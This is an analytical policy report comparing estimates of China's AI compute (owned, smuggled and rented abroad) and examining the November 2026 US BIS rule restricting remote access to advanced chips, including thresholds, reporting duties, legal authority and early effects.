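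A demand estimate also cannot show where the chips are, because answering a question takes the same computation in Johor as in Hangzhou. ChinaTalk suggests that demand figures could help to infer how much Chinese firms rent from Western clouds, presumably by subtracting the chips they have at home. Subtracting the 1.82 million chips at home from the published demand figure of 2.8 million leaves about a million offshore, which matches the simulation, but the corrected demand figure gives a negative result. The 20 percent allowance also fits rented chips poorly, because it allows for hardware in transit, and customers have little reason to pay rent on servers that haven't arrived.

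### Epoch AI's count of owners

Epoch AI publishes separate datasets on who owns AI chips, where they go and who uses them, three questions that ChinaTalk combines.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the top American cloud companies. The Chinese total includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but omits smuggled and rented ones. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from chip companies' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, so a chip can enter the dataset months before anyone switches it on.

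ChinaTalk's parts show how much those omissions matter. The last column below uses the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

| Added in this step | H100e | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1,160,000 | 6% |
| Other Chinese chips | 204,000 | 1,364,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,816,000 | 9% |
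| Chips reached remotely | 1,026,000 | 2,842,000 | 14% |

The second row is effectively Epoch AI's count by owner. The fourth counts chips inside China, and the fifth counts chips that Chinese firms can use. People who quote "5 percent" and "14 percent" may therefore agree on the facts about every chip and differ only in which chips they count as China's.

Ownership figures also depend on who the buyer is acting for. If Megaspeed bought racks with Alibaba's deposits, Epoch AI's method would count them as owned outside China, because the revenue came from a customer in Singapore.

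### Customs records

Epoch AI's import dataset, introduced in October 2026, is the closest thing to a worldwide count of compute by location. Epoch AI uses customs and production figures to estimate China's share since 2022 at about 10 percent.

This share is roughly twice the one from the owner count. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since the import data appeared half a year later. Smuggling is another likely reason. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a server that left Malaysia without the right papers may still have passed through Chinese customs normally. The customs data can therefore include chips that are missing from Nvidia's recorded sales to China. The table above is consistent with this, since adding smuggled and minor Chinese chips lifts the share from 6 to 9 percent.

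Every cross-border shipment should appear twice in trade statistics, once as an export and once as an import. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade for 2024 and 2025. But China generally credits an import to the country that made the goods, while the exporting country may record only the next stop, so a Malaysian-made server shipped through Hong Kong could create a gap without any smuggling.

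Converting the money into compute is harder still, because customs records give the product type and value but usually not the chip model. At the prices Megaspeed's subsidiary paid, $1 billion bought about 33,000 H100e in H100 servers or about 76,000 in GB300 racks. Even if all of the machines were AI servers, the $3.2 billion gap could therefore be anywhere from about 105,000 to 245,000 H100e.

Another way to count compute by location is to list known clusters, using satellite images and press reports. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted national totals from Epoch AI's list and cautioned that the Chinese totals are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

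### Users, without the Chinese ones

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) would settle the matter if it included Chinese labs, but its initial release covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI says it chose these five because they probably had the most compute and because its researchers know the American industry better. It also considers the leading Chinese labs worth tracking, because they compete technically with fewer resources.

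Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows, through its estimate for OpenAI, what data a Chinese figure would need. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The documentation converts that into 1.74 million H100e, using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each chip model needs. As a check, it also calculates a figure from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and an hourly price, which gives 1.64 million. Both figures count the chips available to OpenAI, whether or not they are busy.

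A Chinese company's computing power could be estimated from its power use or its cloud bill if it published either. At the $3.09 an hour that Datasection charges for a B200, or about $1.24 per H100e, each billion dollars of yearly spending abroad would correspond to about 92,000 H100e. ByteDance and Alibaba have not disclosed their offshore spending. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) uses less direct evidence. The postings show which chips a company wants its engineers to know, but Epoch AI acknowledges that judging how much Chinese labs depend on each kind would require data on how much compute they have and how they use it.

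Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five American labs together had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had almost as much as the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk estimates for all the chips inside China, including those that run recommendation feeds and surveillance cameras. The true gap is probably wider, because ChinaTalk counts chips once they are bought, while Epoch AI counts a developer's chips only once they are in service.

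### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published the same month as ChinaTalk's estimate, gives a higher estimate of smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It explicitly excludes cloud compute abroad. Its researchers estimated the number from both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

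The export-side estimate starts with a list of every public allegation that chips had left legitimate supply chains, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. These total about 282,000 H100e. That figure is discounted, because accusations can be false and diverted chips can fail to arrive, and then scaled up for undetected cases. The central guess is that a quarter of all diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. A 25 percent detection rate multiplies the discounted total by four, and a 10 percent rate multiplies it by ten. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e.

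Epoch AI estimated smuggling at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of vendors selling banned chips by the number each one sells. Reporters had found perhaps 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumed that roughly 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, and scaled up for the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI then combined the two estimates by drawing a number from each simulation and averaging them. An extreme draw from one simulation seldom coincides with an extreme draw from the other, so the averages bunch toward the middle, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this narrowed the range. If the errors in the two estimates are related, the range is too narrow. They may be, because both estimates rely on a small body of journalism and probably include some of the same chips. ChinaTalk instead added end points,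 which makes its range too wide if errors are independent.

According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. Epoch AI listed the difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e, as possibly diverted. That is nearly two-fifths of the total in its list of allegations. Its model allows for the possibility that few or none of these chips went to China. Any that Chinese firms rent in Southeast Asia belong in the remote figure instead.

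The estimates also differ in their mix of chip models. CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024 included many A100s, and Epoch AI estimates that they equal about 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counted each chip as a full H100. Epoch AI's overall estimate is still higher because it assumes more of the newer, more powerful B200s and B300s. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure with Epoch AI's median would raise the supply-side total from 2.84 to 3.05 million H100e, a far smaller change than including or excluding remote access makes.

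### Bounds on what China rents

In May 2026, Cassia King estimated only the remote compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) put Chinese companies' use at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

King calculated the upper bound by subtraction, starting with the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts as sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent out computing left about 16 million, most of it with American cloud companies. Subtracting what those clouds had set aside for the leading American labs, including data centers that opened as late as May 2026, left about 11 million. Further sorting Epoch AI's "Other" owners, a mixed group of smaller buyers, reduced the total to 9 million.

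The nine million figure counts all the capacity that was on the market. China could have rented all of it only if every other customer of these clouds, including banks, universities and startups, had rented nothing. King says that the figure is out of proportion to anything reported, and thinks the real figure is probably near the lower bound.

That lower bound comes from journalists' reports of Chinese companies renting American chips, and it holds only if the reported clusters exist at the reported size. King also looks at capacity in Malaysia that Chinese firms "will be renting", and some such plans are scaled back, delayed or cancelled. The true number for a given month could be above or below 670,000.

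King also writes that even a modest share of the American cloud could be adding over 60 percent to China's compute, and that ChinaTalk's figure of one million would add at least 80 percent. ChinaTalk calculates that the same million adds 56 percent. The difference would arise if King's base resembles Epoch AI's owner count of about 1.16 million, while ChinaTalk's base also includes smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese makers.

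Erich Grunewald, an author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute in 2026, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. He deliberately excluded chips rented through remote access because the user doesn't own them. That definition is reasonable for a forecast of what export licenses and Chinese factories will deliver. He also mentioned that ByteDance and Oracle's largest cluster might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents that summer. If it had grown as planned, that one rented cluster would have equaled more than three-quarters of his forecast for the whole country.

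### Totals from late 2026

Estimates made in the autumn are much larger. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimated 4.6 million H100e, again by adding Chinese production, legal imports, smuggling and foreign clouds. Remote access accounted for 1 million of these, the same as in ChinaTalk's April estimate. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million from remote access, but it made this forecast before the American limits of November.

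New hardware can explain much of the rise from 2.84 million. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard, gives the market-research firm IDC's count of accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000, or about 440,000 H100e if all were 910Cs. Nvidia shipped 678,000, but IDC did not say which models they were or whether they included smuggled ones. They would add about 100,000 H100e if all were H20s, or 678,000 if all were H200s.

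ChinaTalk also rebuilt its model. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, puts remote access at about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third. The rented amount seems to have risen slightly, to about 1.2 million H100e, so the share fell because the compute inside China grew. Those figures imply a total of about 6 million H100e, nearly a third more than the Institute for Progress had found weeks earlier.

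Unlike the older totals, the new model separately counts compute that can train the most advanced AI models. ChinaTalk puts the rented share of this compute at a third, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones do. A national total that adds an old A100 in a university basement to a rack of B300s in Johor cannot show this, even if it classifies every chip correctly.

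| Estimate | Counts | Leaves out | Finds for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply side, April 2026 | Chips bought, smuggled, made at home or reached remotely | H200 orders still pending; does not deduct dead chips | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million); 1.82 million without remote access |
| ChinaTalk, demand side, April 2026 | Chips needed for estimated workloads | Location; any use missing from the list | 2.8 million H100e as published; about 1.4 million if idle chips count once |
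| Epoch AI, owners, end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese companies | Smuggled chips, rented chips, other Chinese makers | Just over 5% of world compute |
| Epoch AI, imports, October 2026 | Chips entering or made in each country since 2022 | Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | About 10% of world compute |
| Epoch AI, users, end of 2025 | Chips available to five American labs | All Chinese developers | No figure |
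| Epoch AI, smuggling, through 2025 | Banned chips moved into China | Every other route | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |
| King, May 2026 | American chips that Chinese firms could rent | Chips inside China | 670,000 to 9 million H100e |
| Grunewald, forecast for 2026 | Chips acquired in one year | Rented chips | 320,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1.1 million H100e |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews, October 2026 | Chinese production, imports, smuggling and foreign clouds | How long each rental lasts | 4.6 million H100e, of which 1 million remote |
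| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | All routes, with a separate figure for chips fit to train leading models | Rentals that nobody has discovered, except by assumption | Remote access about a fifth of the total, and a third of the compute fit for leading models |

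## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

Nearly all of these totals describe a period when Chinese firms could rent advanced chips abroad with little interference from the US government. That changed on November 19, 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. Many foreign data centers now need a US license to keep serving Chinese firms, and the companies that sell them chips have to find out who their customers are. The rule may reduce how much compute Chinese firms rent and may also create records of who rents it.

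### How renting became an export matter

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology, and for years it did not treat computing time as any of these. It issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that cloud computing capacity fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud company ships nothing to the user.

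In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The rule would have produced something close to a user count for American clouds, but it would not have covered a Singapore neocloud renting out its own chips. It was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its reporting requirement in January 2025.

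A few days earlier, the Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. According to National Law Review, the rule's restrictions on AI models would have limited cloud services into China. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

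Congress considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips through cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. BIS had lobbied for it, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule, according to WilmerHale.

In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reminded exporters that they needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Genuine data-center operators could keep using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. But less than six months later, BIS decided that an operator might need a license for installed chips, depending on who was using them.

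### The 12 million TPP threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

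A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

The total is the number of chips multiplied by the TPP of each. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s exceed the threshold, so five racks of 72 B200s are enough. Most of the rented clusters in the earlier cases would be far above the threshold.

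| Cluster | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' 300 servers in Malaysia, if H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway | 72 million | 6 |
| INF Tech's racks in Jakarta, if it used all of them | 83 million | 7 |
| Datasection's planned 5,080 B300s in Inzai | 274 million | 23 |
| Aolani's reported 36,000 B200s for ByteDance | 1.3 billion | 108 |

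The first row depends heavily on the type of chip. If the engineers' servers held 2,400 A100s, each with a TPP of 4,992, their total TPP was 11,980,800, just under the threshold.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese firm could rent 757 H100s for a year without triggering the rule and get 6.6 million chip-hours, while renting 5,000 H100s for a week would trigger it and provide 840,000. The 757 H100s could match the chip-hours of DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months.

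BIS adds up the capacity that restricted companies use across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a physical or digital network. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule just by spreading a customer over several buildings. The separate data centers that Moonshot combined, according to The Information, might count as linked, although each provider may not know enough about the other to work out the total.

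BIS has not clearly resolved whether operators must count several customers at one site together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, if ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at a site, they exceed the threshold together but not separately.

### Customer checks and changes of use

Under the rule, a server maker that sells to a Malaysian data center has to obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them directly or indirectly. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Under US export rules, knowledge also includes awareness that something is highly probable.

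The checks also have to cover customers' customers. A license may be necessary if an Indonesian company rents the chips but uses them to train a model for a Chinese company or supply one to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some operators will have to rewrite their contracts to get this information.

In the four engineers' case, the Malaysian data center itself proposed that a local company sign the lease, so a seller who relied on the data center's customer checks could easily have been misled. The new duties are most useful when the operator is honest but careless.

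The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves the chips. An operator that bought B200s for a bank and later rents them to Alibaba may therefore need a license when the customer changes.

The rule does not exempt American operators abroad. Oracle, like Aolani, would need a license to give ByteDance access above the threshold in Johor. The rule's text does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

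BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, posts or videos. The exemption applies only if the system does nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. ByteDance could run TikTok's recommendations on exempt chips but could not use the same system to generate videos. Satellite images would not show how the chips were being used, so BIS would need access to the operator's records, or an inspection, to confirm compliance.

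### Deadlines and shipments to five countries

Data centers that already provided a "significant" volume of compute to restricted companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 to continue doing so. Filing an application by that date is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, though the term may refer to the 12 million TPP threshold. BIS will decide applications case by case, and operators that continue without a license risk losing access to future exports.

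A separate license requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because of the risk that buyers would divert the chips. It does not require the license for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

Oracle can therefore import chips into Malaysia without the country license, but it still needs a license to rent more than a certain number of them to ByteDance. Aolani may need licenses for both importing the chips and renting them out, unless it has an American parent.

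### What BIS will and won't know

The rule creates several kinds of records, but none is a census of users.

| Record | Does it go to BIS routinely? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| License application | Yes | A proposed shipment or use, and the parties the applicant identifies |
| Exporter's customer checks | No, the exporter keeps them | How a data center screens its customers and their owners |
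| Monthly report for the five countries | Yes | Chips going to recipients with American parents |
| Recommender filing | Yes | An arrangement for which the exporter claims the exemption |

License applications are likely to be the most informative about Chinese tenants, because an operator must apply to keep one. But an operator that drops its Chinese customers doesn't need to apply, and one that hides them won't. If BIS receives no application from a data center in Johor, it can't tell from that alone whether the Chinese tenant has left, uses too little compute to need a license, or is still there illegally.

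According to National Law Review (2026), suppliers must file monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the product, quantity and TPP. BIS could add up new shipments to Oracle in Malaysia to find the model and number of chips, which Epoch AI has to infer from cooling equipment and construction dates. BIS would still need earlier sales records to count chips delivered before the rule, and later records to learn whether any chips had moved.

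The reports would improve counts of computing power by location and owner much more than counts by user. A supplier may name Oracle as the recipient without knowing how Oracle divides its capacity each week among tenants such as ByteDance. If "additional end users" includes cloud tenants, a report could name ByteDance, but it would still omit how many hours the company rented and which models it trained.

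Exporters' records have a similar limit. BIS expects exporters to collect enough information to show that they did not know of a prohibited use, and to produce it on request. Those records contain what the data center told its supplier at the time of sale. The data center's customers can change the following month, and the supplier may not hear of it until the operator orders more chips.

Most use below the threshold will not appear in these records. If fifty unlinked data centers each rented 757 H100s to Chinese firms, they would supply about 38,000 H100e, or about 3 percent of the 1.2 million implied by ChinaTalk's November figures. Supplying all 1.2 million would take nearly 1,600 such data centers. Small leases could therefore hide several serious training clusters, but probably not most of the present total.

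If the rule makes foreign capacity scarce, Chinese firms could also move some of their rentals to the United States. American cloud companies would then hold the relevant figures, which they have so far kept private.

Outside researchers may learn little from the new records because US law generally keeps license applications confidential. Unless governments share the records or publish totals, analysts will still need satellite images, company filings and newspaper sources.

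### Whether BIS has the authority

The legal dispute is about whether BIS is regulating a chip or a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. That language easily covers a new shipment to a data center, even when BIS refuses it because of what a remote customer will do. It is harder to apply to a chip that stays in the same rack while its owner rents it to a different customer, because only data moves.

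BIS's best argument is that export law has long depended on how buyers use equipment as well as where it goes, so the same machine can need a license for one factory but not for another. On this view, renting a chip to Alibaba changes the chip's use, and the operator needs permission for that change even if it calls the rental a service.

WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule. Critics can point out that BIS advised for years that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and then sought a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review of agency actions, so an operator might have to wait for an enforcement case to test BIS's authority.

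BIS's claim about past deployments is more contentious. The agency now says its 2023 rule already required a license if a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of the center's compute. It wants companies that violated that requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service.

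This claim could make the new records less complete. Suppose ByteDance has used 60 percent of a data center since 2024. If the operator applied to continue the lease, it would give BIS evidence of what BIS considers an old violation. Some operators may decide it is safer to end the lease quietly, and BIS would then learn less about how much compute Chinese firms had been renting. Clear protection for companies that disclose past leases would probably improve the count, but it would also forgive some that knew the risk.

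The rule's origins may also affect its enforcement. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that government officials disagreed over whether to issue it. A future administration, or a reluctant BIS, could approve many of the licenses.

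### Nvidia's 51 percent demand

Nvidia's reported demand that cloud partners provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms resembles the older 50 percent test, but the two would give different results for some data centers. A data center with two Chinese tenants, each using 40 percent of its services, would break Nvidia's reported limit. If BIS looks at each company separately, neither tenant would be the primary user under its reading of the 2023 rule.

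Nvidia's condition that a provider keep its Chinese share below half does not ensure compliance with the new limit of 12 million TPP, except for very small providers. A neocloud with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese firms and meet the condition, but those chips would have about 176 million TPP, nearly 15 times the limit.

Nvidia's demand could still help with estimates if partners had to document their customers, but a verbal instruction may not require this. It is also unclear whether "services" means revenue, chips or hours. A provider that offered Chinese firms a discount could earn less than half its revenue from them while renting them more than half its chips.

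### Tracking chips and verifying their location

Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets owners of its data-center chips monitor readings such as power use and utilization. Reliable utilization readings would improve estimates of training runs, but an owner hiding a customer has little reason to share them.

Researchers have also proposed ways to check where a chip is. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one in a 2024 paper on location verification for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that other machines don't have. The server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

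maximum distance ≈ round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometers away, which is consistent with its being in Johor. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least about 38 milliseconds to respond. A slow response is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay the response of a chip that is where it should be.

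This method could help with Megaspeed, where the dispute is partly about whether chips left Southeast Asia. If inspectors had a list of serial numbers and each chip responded from the expected region, they could largely rule out smuggling. They still would not know whether customers in China were renting the chips, because a chip in Johor responds the same way whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

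Checking what ran on a chip is much harder. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors could examine a sample of chips to see whether their snapshots matched it. The method needs chips that inspectors can trust and a developer who hands over the records. It is better suited to an agreement between governments than to finding a lease that both parties want to hide.

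### Monitoring rented compute or cutting it off

BIS can refuse a license application and end the lease, or approve it on condition that the operator reports regularly on the customer. It has promised to review applications case by case, so which it does will depend on individual decisions that outsiders may never see.

The argument for cutting off Chinese firms is that a developer can send a trained model's weights home in hours or days, after which the United States can do nothing about them, even if the lease ends. BIS justifies the rule by citing the risk that restricted countries could use such models in weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Rented chips also matter more for training than their share of the total suggests.

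The argument for monitoring is that it is easier to watch and cut off access to rented chips than to chips in China. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud companies could help governments by keeping records and verifying what customers do. A legal lease also gives an operator less reason to lie. National Law Review similarly asks why anyone would smuggle chips to China when they could apparently sell the computing time lawfully.

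Which argument is stronger depends on what Chinese firms would do without the leases. Refusing licenses would slow them if they could not replace the capacity, but if they smuggled more chips, the United States would lose some of its ability to observe and interrupt their work. High prices in China, such as Moonshot's reported rent in Qingyang, suggest that replacement would be difficult, at least for the newest chips.

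To monitor tenants, BIS would also need to know whether they were training a leading model or answering users' questions, and whether they had switched from one to the other. Customer checks alone can't establish this. If operators can't supply the information, the government mostly learns from a reporting license that the lease exists. That would greatly improve an estimate of computing power, but it would be a weak safeguard against the model the government is worried about.

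### Early effects

By early December the rule had been in force for less than two weeks, and the main deadline for existing data centers was more than two months away. The first reported effects are therefore cancellations and warnings rather than measured drops in computing power.

Moonshot's $150 million lease in Indonesia was reportedly among the cancellations. At Datasection's price of $3.09 an hour for a B200, that sum would rent about 5,500 chips for a year or 1,850 for three years, both well above the threshold. It would rent 333 B200s, just below the threshold, for more than 16 years, so the lease was very likely large enough to fall under the rule.

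The other evidence is harder to interpret. Oracle's reported cancellation of its lease to Tencent and the loss of Datasection's large order seem to have come before the rule, perhaps in anticipation of it. Tencent's warning about its next model concerns the rule more directly, but it is a forecast.

An estimate made in December should not subtract all remote access because of these reports, since some operators will still be using the transition period and some may obtain licenses. It also should not carry forward every lease from earlier lists. A column showing whether each lease is active, awaiting a license or reportedly canceled would avoid counting one announcement as an immediate loss of 1.2 million H100e.

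The rule may also reduce the computing power available in China. It gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to treat advanced chips designed by Chinese companies as exempt from data-center controls. Chinese suppliers' overseas production could fall as a result, but estimating the drop would require knowing each chip's model and factory.

### Counting chips that can be withdrawn

Planners often need to know how much compute a country could use during a crisis, and a lease is worth less then than it is in an ordinary year. One way to include this is to count chip-years over the planning period:

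usable compute = home chips × period + rented chips × time until cutoff

ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 4.8 million H100e inside China and 1.2 million rented abroad. Over a year, they would provide 6 million H100e-years if all the leases continued, or 5.1 million (4.8 million plus 0.3 million) if the operators cut off every Chinese customer after three months. The number of chips on the first day of the year would be the same in both cases.

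Over those three months, one-tenth of the rented chips, running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, would perform about 3.7 × 10^26 operations, or about ten times the training compute of the largest Llama 3.1. The developer could also download its partly trained model. At 100 megabits per second, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take about 35 hours. A planner who simply removed rented compute from the total would miss a model that the developer had already downloaded to its home country.

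How quickly a cutoff works depends on the operator. A cloud company can close a customer's account almost immediately, but BIS can't remotely turn off a chip in Malaysia. It can notify a company that particular transactions need a license, threaten its future chip supplies or put it on the Entity List. An operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips has good reason to comply, but the incentive is weaker for one that has all the chips it needs and depends on a Chinese customer, especially if its own government stays neutral.

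BIS anticipated that problem. In its rule, it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status under US export controls. Those threats may work on a government that trades heavily with the United States, but they would probably take longer to work than closing an account, and a host government might resist them if it thought the crisis was not its concern.

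The United States also has to know about a lease before it can ask anyone to end it. If officials found only the roughly 670,000 H100e that King collected from press reports, and operators cut off all of that, about 530,000 of the 1.2 million would remain. Smaller, better-hidden leases are the most likely to be missing from an estimate and to survive a cutoff.

Chinese and American planners should therefore use different figures for the same chips. A Chinese planner who wants to be sure of having enough compute should count almost none of the rented capacity after the first days of a crisis. An American planner who wants to avoid underestimating China should count it until evidence shows that operators have ended the leases, and keep counting the undiscovered part after that.

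China could also replace some of the computing power it lost. The roughly 600,000 H200s awaiting Beijing's approval in Hong Kong equal about half of the rented total. Installing them would take time, power and data center space, but Beijing might release them quickly if it faced a cutoff. An estimate that subtracts the leases and excludes the Hong Kong chips could be too low within months.
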